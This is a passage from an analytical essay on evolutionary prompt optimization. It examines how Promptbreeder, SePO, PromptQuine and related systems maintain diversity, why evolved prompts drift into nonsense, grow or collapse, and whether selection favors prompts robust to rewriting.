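In one experiment, evolved neural networks steered simulated robots through a maze. Two robots counted as different if they ended in different places. Ordinary evolution rewarded robots for ending near the goal, which drew them into dead ends close to it. On the harder of two mazes, ordinary evolution succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4, and novelty search in 39. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal only so that it could stop the run.

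Novelty search did much worse when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, because robots could then be novel by wandering off into empty space. Only 5 of 100 runs succeeded, compared with 2 of 100 for ordinary evolution. A search for novel wording would probably have the same problem, since there are endless new ways to write a useless instruction.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that rewards both coverage and quality. The user chooses a few features, which for prompts might be length and formality, and divides their possible values into cells. A new candidate is kept if its cell is empty or if it outscores the occupant, and the program picks parents at random from the occupied cells. A long, formal prompt that scores 0.30 can therefore survive alongside a short one that scores 0.80, and is just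 as likely to become a parent. Mouret and Clune found that selecting for coverage in this way often improved the best solution too.

Lehman and Stanley distinguish methods that seek diversity for its own sake from ordinary diversity maintenance, which weakens selection but still lets fitness guide the search. Most of Promptbreeder's diversity mechanisms work in this ordinary way.

### What Promptbreeder's devices change

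| Device | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity filter | Leaves a prompt out of the list the mutator reads if it is more than 0.95 similar to another entry | In the two operators that list the current population |
| Mislabeled ranking | Lists prompts from worst to best but describes the order as descending | In the rank-and-index operator |
| Sampling temperature | Starts between 1.0 and 2.0, then evolves | Throughout, though the designers also list it as a remedy for stuck runs |
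| Random strings | Puts about 50 random characters in front of a prompt before the model reads it | When a run is stuck |
| Fitness sharing | Lowers the scores of prompts that resemble others | When a run is stuck |

The filter affects only what the mutator reads. A near-duplicate that the filter leaves off the list stays in the population and competes as usual.

Fernando and colleagues noticed that the mutator model tended to imitate entries near the end of a list, so they put the best prompts there. But with a truthful label, the new prompt was too similar to the last entry. The false label countered this while keeping the best prompts where they had the most influence.

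Temperature and random strings also act on the text that the model produces. In Price equation terms, these devices mainly change transmission, and tournaments still select for accuracy. Fitness sharing, by contrast, changes which candidates win.

Fernando and colleagues don't say how they decided that a run was stuck, or which of their reported runs needed the remedies. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) describes a more explicit trigger. Its system waits until the best scores have stayed unchanged for a set period before evolving the prompts that generate new candidates. Since this step runs only when progress stops, its purpose is clearly to improve the score.

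### How fitness sharing changes selection

Fitness sharing divides a prompt's score by its total similarity to the population:

shared score(x) = score(x) / Σ similarity(x, y)

The sum runs over every prompt y, including x itself. Fernando and colleagues give no formula, but *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) uses a common version in which similarity is 1 − d/δ, where d is the distance between two prompts and δ is the radius beyond which they no longer affect each other.

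Suppose a prompt scores 0.80 and has one near-identical twin. Its similarities to itself and its twin add up to about 2, so its shared score is about 0.40. A prompt that scores 0.60 and resembles no other prompt keeps its 0.60 and wins the tournament, although it answers fewer questions correctly.

With accuracy alone, the better kind of prompt would tend to take over the population. With sharing, each kind's score falls as it spreads, and the population settles when the two shared scores are equal. In a population of 50, that happens at about 29 prompts of the better kind and 21 of the other, roughly the ratio of 0.80 to 0.60.

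The strength of the effect depends on how the program measures similarity. Promptbreeder uses BERT, a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers for comparison. If unrelated prompts still counted as 0.7 similar and there were no cutoff, the similarities would add up to 35.6 for the prompt with a twin and 35.3 for the lone prompt. The better prompt would then win easily, and would keep winning until at least 41 of the 50 prompts were near-copies of it.

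So while sharing is on, Promptbreeder selects parents partly for being unusual, but it still chooses the final prompt by accuracy. The prompt that scored 0.80 could therefore lose its tournament because of its twin and still be the final choice.

Sharing based on wording can also reward differences that don't matter. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) favors implicit sharing, in which candidates compete for limited resources and nobody has to define a distance between them. In prompt evolution, each training question could be worth one point, split among the prompts that answer it correctly.

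Suppose the twins answer the same eight of ten questions, and the lone prompt answers six of those eight. Each twin gets half a point for each of the two questions that only the twins answer and a third of a point for each of the other six, for a total of 3 points. The lone prompt gets 2 points. It wins under sharing by wording but loses here, because it answers no question that the twins miss. GEPA's frontier similarly protects prompts that solve questions others miss.

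### Does variety pay?

SePO keeps an archive of earlier prompts as possible starting points. Tao and colleagues replaced this archive with a linear search that always builds on the latest candidate.

| Task | Handwritten task prompt | SePO with archive | SePO with linear search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'25 | 57.55 | 64.22 | 57.24 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 37.30 | 43.39 | 41.58 |
| GPQA | 76.46 | 78.18 | 73.74 |
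| MBPP | 91.20 | 96.20 | 91.10 |
| Sudoku | 96.95 | 99.90 | 99.55 |
| Average | 71.89 | 76.38 | 72.64 |

The linear search lowered the average score by 3.74 points, more than twice the drop from keeping the handwritten rewriter prompt. On three tasks, it finally scored lower than the handwritten task prompt that SePO was supposed to improve on.

The archive doesn't reward difference, though. SePO admits prompts by their scores and picks parents with a probability proportional to

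exp((s − best score)/τ) / (1 + c)^0.4

where s is the prompt's score, c is the number of children it has already had, and τ controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. A prompt with three children is about 57% as likely to be picked as an equally good one with none. This spreads the search over more starting points, but no part of the formula measures whether their texts differ.

Besides variety, the experiment removed the ability to recover from a bad rewrite. A linear search can't return to an earlier prompt, which alone could explain why its results were worse than the handwritten prompt's. A fairer control would always build on the best prompt so far, so the search could recover from mistakes without keeping several lineages going.

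Some systems count variety as part of success, so their results are hard to use as evidence that variety raises accuracy. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) evolves numerical versions of prompts and judges them by a quality-diversity score, which rewards both filling more cells of an archive and filling them with better entries. Its method scored 41.3% higher than an earlier one on creative writing. On a coding benchmark, the score fell by 16% when the researchers stopped evolving the prompts. That ablation shows that evolution helped fill the archive with good entries, but it doesn't show that keeping an archive improved the best entry.

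Even an explicit reward for novelty may not make a population much more varied. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, a language model compares each new entry with its nearest neighbors to judge whether it is novel enough to archive. The archive kept growing throughout the runs, but its measured diversity changed little after about 100 evaluations. The paper's likely explanation is that new entries differed from their neighbors but fell within the range of ideas the archive already covered. The model that proposed the entries may also have generated few ideas outside that range.

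### Removing the protection

Wang and colleagues tested more directly what happens without diversity devices. Their program, PromptQuine, improves a prompt made of worked examples by deleting tokens from it. They compared several versions of the program on rating Yelp reviews, using the small model GPT-2 and three starting prompts.

In the plain version, parents and offspring competed together and only the fittest survived. The researchers used it to show how severe premature convergence can be, with most prompts becoming similar and most mutations no longer helping. They then tried several remedies:

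- picking parents at random
- forbidding repeated changes to the same token
- temporarily enlarging the population when progress stopped
- replacing the whole population with randomly mutated offspring when progress stopped
- fitness sharing

Most of these versions did worse than PromptQuine's design and barely shortened prompts any further between 4,000 and 10,000 iterations. Fitness sharing was slow. The best remedy was replacing the whole population, which resembles PromptQuine's approach, called regularized evolution. In regularized evolution, only new offspring compete for places in the next population, which protects variety without measuring it because a successful parent can't stay indefinitely. In Promptbreeder, by contrast, the winner of each tournament stays unchanged.

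Wang and colleagues suspect that fitness sharing was too sensitive to the scale of their scores. Their settings may also have weakened it. The sharing radius was two tokens, and each mutation deleted one to four tokens with equal probability, so about three quarters of offspring were too far from their parents for either to lower the other's score. In preliminary experiments on classification tasks, the researchers also found no significant advantage from novelty search over selecting on a single task score. They still suggest novelty search when adding new tokens, because selection by score might discard useful additions too early.

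How much diversity protection a population needs also depends on how the program replaces its members. *T-GADE* (2026) tests a temperature that controls how much diversity a population retains, which is separate from the mutator's sampling temperature, with ten runs per setting. In training, an algorithm that replaced candidates one at a time did best at a temperature of zero and got slowly worse as it rose. Another, which replaced candidates a generation at a time, collapsed at zero and did best with a small positive value. On held-out problems that tested transfer, neither the temperature nor the algorithm made a clear difference.

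Fernando and colleagues report no ablation of the filter, the false label, the random strings or fitness sharing. The closest evidence comes from removing the varied starting prompts, which lowered training scores more than any other ablation did. Those prompts also contained useful elaborations of the task, so reduced variety can't explain all of the drop.

Promptbreeder would still have a source of new material without these devices. If the program picks evenly among the eight operators that write new text, the zero-order operator will write a fresh prompt for about 3 of the 25 copies made in each generation. But those prompts come from the same mutator and problem description, and neutral chains suggest that a model can return to a few forms even when nothing selects among them.

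## What does selection favor in prompts over many generations?

In a loop like Promptbreeder, the mutator rewrites every part of a prompt, including parts that have no effect on the score. Selection can't preserve those parts, so their wording depends on the mutator and on what each copy inherits. Promptbreeder's few-shot runs, in which each unit also carries worked examples, include extreme cases of this drift.

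### Prompts that turned into nonsense

Fernando and colleagues print the best few-shot unit for six sets of math problems, with the number of mutations before it appeared.

| Dataset | Mutations | First task prompt | Second task prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 610 | "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral." | "Have you solved a problem like this before?" | 100.0% |
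| GSM8K | 1,010 | "I would solve the math word problem without using a calculator…" | "1, 2, 3, 4" | 83.5% |
| AQuA-RAT | 1,400 | "Read through the multiple choice math word problem…" | "Solve the multiple choice math word problem…" | 64.6% |
| AddSub | 1,600 | "The mutant" | "mutant" | 87.1% |
| SingleEq | 2,010 | "Do not believe in anything simply because you have heard it…" | "ANALYZE THE FOLLOWING FOUR QUANTITIES…" | 98.9% |
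| SVAMP | 2,400 | "08-02-2013 - 09-02-2013" | "Tell me about the history of [PROMPT1]…" | 93.7% |

The word "mutant" probably comes from the marker "INSTRUCTION MUTANT" in the program's rewriting requests. One of the AddSub unit's worked examples contains what seems to be an earlier task prompt, which reads like a video game manual: "You can use the arrow keys to move around." A correct solution to a problem about seashells follows it.

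Other nonsense also came from the loop's own instructions. The second prompt for SVAMP echoes a seed mutation prompt about the "history, impact, and current status of X". On a task that asks for a word's first letter, the unit that scored 100% had as its first task prompt the mislabeled heading that the rank-and-index operator shows the mutator. The prompts therefore drifted toward text that the mutator kept seeing, rather than at random.

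Fernando and colleagues explain that the worked examples dominate in few-shot runs, so the task prompts matter less. Each example records the question, the task prompts used at the time, the working and the answer, so it can preserve an instruction that the task prompts have since lost. In the first-letter unit, two of the three examples still contain the sentence "Write out the first letter of each input." The mutator rewrites task prompts but not examples, and the program replaces an example only with another that led to a correct answer. A useful instruction was therefore more likely to survive in an example than in the task prompt. They don't report a run with blank task prompts, which would show whether the nonsense in the task prompts had any effect.

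The three units with the most mutations are also the only three with nonsense in both prompts. This would happen one time in 20 if the number of mutations made no difference, so it is only weak evidence that drift builds up over a run.

Drift also appears without worked examples. The second prompt of the zero-shot winner on AddSub was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." The model has already written out its reasoning before it reaches this prompt, and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" probably follows the prompt, as it does in the printed few-shot examples. The model can then give the answer regardless of the second prompt's content.

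Zhuravlev, Khairullin and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective Prompt*, also observed in other systems that even large models got decent scores with partly or entirely irrelevant prompts, so the final prompts could stray far from their intended meaning. They give no figures.

### A false description that survived

The winning prompts for CommonsenseQA inherited the inaccurate phrase "math word problem" from the problem description. That description is identical to the one for AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra questions, so someone probably copied it by mistake.

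The first winning prompt repeats that description word for word. Since a run starts from rewrites of the description, the mutator must have reproduced it. The same sentence contains a useful instruction to choose from (A) to (E), and the false words may have spread because selection favored that instruction. Promptbreeder's zero-order operators also keep giving the mutator the description, so the false words could return after a rewrite had deleted them.

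On MultiArith, the zero-shot winner contains the full problem description in both prompts, and in this case the description is true. A sentence from the description can therefore survive whether it is true or false, so its survival is weak evidence that it helps.

Zhuravlev and colleagues give the model a short task description during every crossover and mutation to keep prompts relevant. This should prevent prompts like "The mutant", but if the description is false, it would also keep putting the false description back into the prompts.

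### How useful a phrase must be to last

A phrase can disappear even if it helps. Suppose that few prompts in a large population contain it, that these prompts win a fraction q of their tournaments, and that a rewrite deletes the phrase with probability b. A winner stays in the population unchanged and also leaves one rewritten copy. On average, each prompt with the phrase therefore leads to

q × (2 − b)

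prompts with the phrase in the next generation. The phrase spreads only if this number is above 1, which means that q must exceed 1/(2 − b).

If rewriting deletes the phrase half the time, prompts that contain it must win more than two thirds of their tournaments for it to persist. For prompts with an accuracy near 80%, tested on 100 questions each, this requires a true accuracy advantage of about 2.4 percentage points. The required advantage is 0.8 points if rewriting deletes the phrase 20% of the time, and about 5 points if it deletes the phrase 80% of the time. These figures ignore the chance that the mutator adds the phrase back.

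The calculation suggests that Promptbreeder favors general advice. A rule that helps with only 2% of the questions in a task adds at most 2 points, and it would tend to disappear if rewriting deleted it half the time. An instruction to show one's working can affect every question, so it can add much more.

The probability b depends on the mutator's instructions. A model told to keep the existing text and add to it will rarely delete anything, so rules with small benefits can accumulate, along with text that has no benefit. A model told to summarize will delete most details.

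### Growth

Singhal and colleagues also measured how much TextGrad and PrefPO lengthened the IFEval-Hard prompts over 15 rounds. In the table, repetition is the percentage-point increase in the share of three-word sequences that repeat.

| Optimizer | Length compared with the original | Increase in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 14.7 times | 11.7 |
| PrefPO | 4.7 times | 4.4 |
| PrefPO told to make minimal changes | 2.2 times | 1.2 |

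The paper's introduction says that TextGrad's prompts grew "up to" 14.7 times, but the results give this figure as an average, with a standard deviation of 10.75, so some prompts must have grown much more. A model that lengthened a prompt by 20% each round would make it about 15 times as long after 15 rounds.

The evidence on prompt hacking showed that extra restrictions can help a prompt pass its tests, so selection may have contributed to the prompts' length. But much of that length was unnecessary. For one of the original prompts, TextGrad's version has 4,002 characters, PrefPO's has 350, and the version with minimal changes has 302. All three passed every test run, so selecting by score would not favor the longest.

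The last two rows of the table are the best evidence that the mutator's instructions matter, because the two versions differ only in the request for minimal changes. That request cut average growth by more than half. Fewer prompts passed all 20 runs with the request, though the confidence intervals overlap.

On a different benchmark, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Singhal and colleagues also found that 34% of the text in prompts from MIPROv2 was repetitive, compared with 1.4% for PrefPO. MIPROv2 searches for good combinations of instructions and worked examples, and examples in a shared format repeat phrases. The 34% therefore doesn't show that repeated rewriting makes prompts repetitive.

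SePO's prompts grew more usefully. Tao and colleagues report that the evolved task prompts keep the original's role and answer format and add a procedure aimed at the failures on that task. The rewriting model receives those failures, and its own evolved prompt favors additions over large changes. This makes b low, so rules for rare errors can last.

Promptbreeder limited each rewrite to 50 tokens in its math runs, so task prompts could not keep growing. The SingleEq prompt about not believing things stops mid-sentence, probably because of this limit.

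### Collapse

Repeated rewriting can also destroy a long prompt. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) studied Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in which a model keeps notes on what it has learned and rewrites them in full as it goes. The study used tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated apps.

After 60 steps, the model's notes contained 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored without any notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. They present one case, but they argue that the risk applies to any method in which a model rewrites all of its accumulated text.

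Dynamic Cheatsheet adopted the new notes without comparing them with the old ones. In a Promptbreeder tournament on 100 tasks, notes with 57.1% accuracy would beat notes with 66.7% accuracy only about 8% of the time. The long notes would also stay in the population while the program tested the shortened copy. So selection could have stopped this collapse, but a series of smaller cuts, each lowering accuracy by less than a percentage point, would be much harder to detect in tournaments.

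Zhang and colleagues also describe a slower loss of detail, which they call brevity bias. They cite work on software testing in which optimizers repeatedly produced nearly identical instructions, such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". The optimized prompts often had the same faults as their starting prompts, much like the winning prompts on CommonsenseQA.

Their system, ACE, addresses this by changing how the text is copied. The notes are a list of separate items, and a model proposes small additions or corrections. Ordinary code merges these into the list, so the model never has to reproduce unchanged items. ACE outperformed strong baselines by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks, but it differs from them in other ways too, so the whole gain can't be attributed to keeping the items separate.

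Growth and collapse thus both result mainly from how a model changes text when copying it, which the Price equation counts as transmission. The copying instructions strongly affect which one occurs. The score can favor short or long prompts, as Promptbreeder's one-word prompt for GSM8K and its long prompts for detecting hate speech show.

### Survival of the flattest

Over many generations, a prompt's success depends on the scores of its rewritten copies as well as its own. Biologists call it "survival of the flattest" when a variant outcompetes a fitter one because mutations do it little harm. The phrase comes from picturing fitness as a landscape, where a fragile variant sits on a narrow peak and a robust one sits on a broad, flat hill.

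If every descendant is a mutated copy, and broken copies leave no descendants, a variant's long-run success depends on

score × share of its mutated copies that still work

Suppose prompt A scores 0.80 but only 40% of its rewrites still work, while prompt B scores 0.76 and 90% of its rewrites work. Multiplying each prompt's score by its share of working rewrites gives 0.32 for A and 0.68 for B, so B's descendants take over even though A itself scores higher.

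Wilke and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2001 in Avida, the virtual world of self-copying programs. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes the experiment. Wilke's team evolved pairs of organisms from a common ancestor, one adapted to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one. The organisms adapted to the high rate had lower fitness, but in every pair they outcompeted their partners once the mutation rate was high enough.

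Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula for bell-shaped fitness peaks with random mutation. The long-run growth rate of a population on such a peak is

height of the peak × (2 / (2 + r + √(r² + 4r)))^(d/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions in which variants can differ, and r is the squared ratio of the typical mutation size to the peak's width. With 10 dimensions and r = 0.1, a peak of height 1 gives a growth rate of 0.21. A peak half as high but about three times as wide has r = 0.01 and gives 0.30, so selection favors the wider peak. Harris cites an experiment on viruses, *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, as confirmation of the prediction.

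Selection favors flatter peaks, where mutations do less harm, only when the mutation rate is high enough. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* describes a threshold above which a population can no longer stay on the higher, narrower peak. According to *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems*, the flattest variant also loses if it reproduces too slowly compared with the fittest, and robustness doesn't evolve if the population size times the mutation rate is too small. Promptbreeder makes 25 mutated copies per generation, which may be enough, but its runs are short.

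*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* objects to treating the flattest as the opposite of the fittest, arguing that robustness to mutation is part of fitness, alongside the speed of reproduction, and becomes more important as the mutation rate rises. Likewise, when a robust prompt survives in prompt evolution, the loop is selecting it for its robustness, which the stated score doesn't measure.

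### Why keeping the winner helps fragile prompts

Because Promptbreeder mutates only one of a winner's two descendants, a prompt's success there depends on

score × (1/2 + 1/2 × share of its mutated copies that still work)

For prompt A, this gives 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, and for prompt B, 0.76 × 0.95 = 0.72. B's advantage is now about 1.3 to 1, down from more than 2 to 1.

This formula assumes that prompts leave descendants in proportion to their scores, but in Promptbreeder they have to win tournaments to leave any. When each is scored on 100 questions, A beats B about 75% of the time. Suppose both beat every broken copy, and rewriting never repairs a broken copy or turns A into B. If the program mutated both of a winner's descendants, A would die out, because even if it won every tournament, it would leave only 0.8 working copies per generation on average.

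If the program keeps the winner unchanged, both prompts survive. A large population settles at about 40% A, 34% B and 26% broken copies. A, the fragile prompt, is the most common, though it would have disappeared without this protection.

Choosing the best unit from the whole run also protects fragile prompts, because such a prompt can be the final result even if all its rewrites failed and none of its descendants remain.

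Harris proves that such protection guarantees a minimum average fitness over many generations. Suppose every program has a probability of at least η of producing a descendant at least as fit as itself. The population's geometric mean fitness over many generations is then at least η times the highest fitness it can reach. Keeping the winner unchanged makes η at least 1/2. Under the stronger condition that every program can leave a "locked" copy of itself, fitness converges to the highest reachable value. An unchanged winner in Promptbreeder isn't locked, because it goes on producing mutated copies. Harris also assumes a fixed fitness for each program, so neither result transfers exactly to tournaments.

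Harris warns that models of random, reversible mutation are a poor fit for AI systems that design their successors, because design is directed and one-way. This partly applies to prompts, since a mutator can identify the important sentence in a prompt and keep it. The share of rewrites that still work therefore depends on the model as well as the prompt. But models that rewrite short texts often return to earlier versions, so prompt evolution isn't entirely one-way.

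### What tests exist

Nobody seems to have tested survival of the flattest on prompts. The closest test is probably *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, in which lethal mutations became less common during a simulated evolution of neural networks, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common. The paper interprets this as survival of the flattest.

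*Flatness-Aware Prompt Selection Improves Accuracy and Sample Efficiency* (2023) favors prompts whose performance changes little when the model's weights change slightly, and finds that this helps to pick better prompts. The result is less relevant here than it sounds, because a prompt could be robust to changes in the weights and still fail after a small change in its own wording.

A small experiment could test whether selection favors robustness to mutation. One could take ten prompts from early in a run and ten with similar scores from late in the same run, have the same mutator rewrite each one 20 times, and score the 400 results. If selection favored robustness, more of the late prompts' rewrites would score as well as the originals. A control run with random scores would show whether the mutator alone makes prompts more robust, for example by moving them toward wording it tends to reproduce.

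If the effect occurs, repetition may be one form of it. Suppose each rewrite deletes any given sentence half of the time. An instruction that appears once survives 50% of rewrites, while one that appears in three separate sentences survives 88%, even though the repetition doesn't raise the score. The first evolved prompt for detecting hate speech defines hate speech twice. But a mutator told to summarize would probably remove all the duplicates at once, and redundant text could also result from drift.

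The nonsense prompts in the few-shot runs could also reflect selection for robustness to rewriting. If the worked examples contain everything the model needs, almost any rewrite of the task prompt leaves the score unchanged, so selection could favor units that rely on their examples. A simpler explanation is that good examples raise accuracy, and the published results can't separate the two explanations.

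### How short the runs are

| Experiment | Length | Does a score decide which texts survive? |
|---|---|---|
| SePO, each stage | 5 generations of 2 candidates | Yes |
| PrefPO and TextGrad on IFEval-Hard | 15 rounds | Only when choosing the final prompt |
| Promptbreeder's math runs | 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations, or 20 to 40 generations | Yes |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld | At least 61 steps | No |
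| Neutral chains of programs | 300 rewrites | No |

Some Promptbreeder runs may have been longer than the table suggests. At 25 mutated copies per generation, the 2,400 mutations listed for SVAMP would take 96 generations, or 48 if that number counts evaluations. A typical surviving prompt would have gone through roughly 24 to 48 rewrites. That is still fewer than most of Gurkan and colleagues' neutral chains needed before new programs became scarce.

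PromptQuine's runs were much longer, up to 10,000 iterations, and did include selection. But PromptQuine only deletes tokens, so its runs don't show what a language model would add or rephrase over that many iterations.

Experimenters have observed task prompts turning into nonsense, a false description surviving, prompts growing over 15 rounds, and a long set of notes collapsing. It is an extrapolation to say that prompts would keep growing, that nonsense would spread further, or that a population would settle into a stable balance between the score and the mutator's biases. It is more speculative to say that prompts evolve to withstand rewriting, because the evidence comes from models and experiments with other kinds of replicators.

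To match the 300 rewrites in the program chains, Promptbreeder would have to run for 300 generations. That would take 15,000 evaluations and, at the rate Fernando and colleagues report, about 4.5 billion input tokens.
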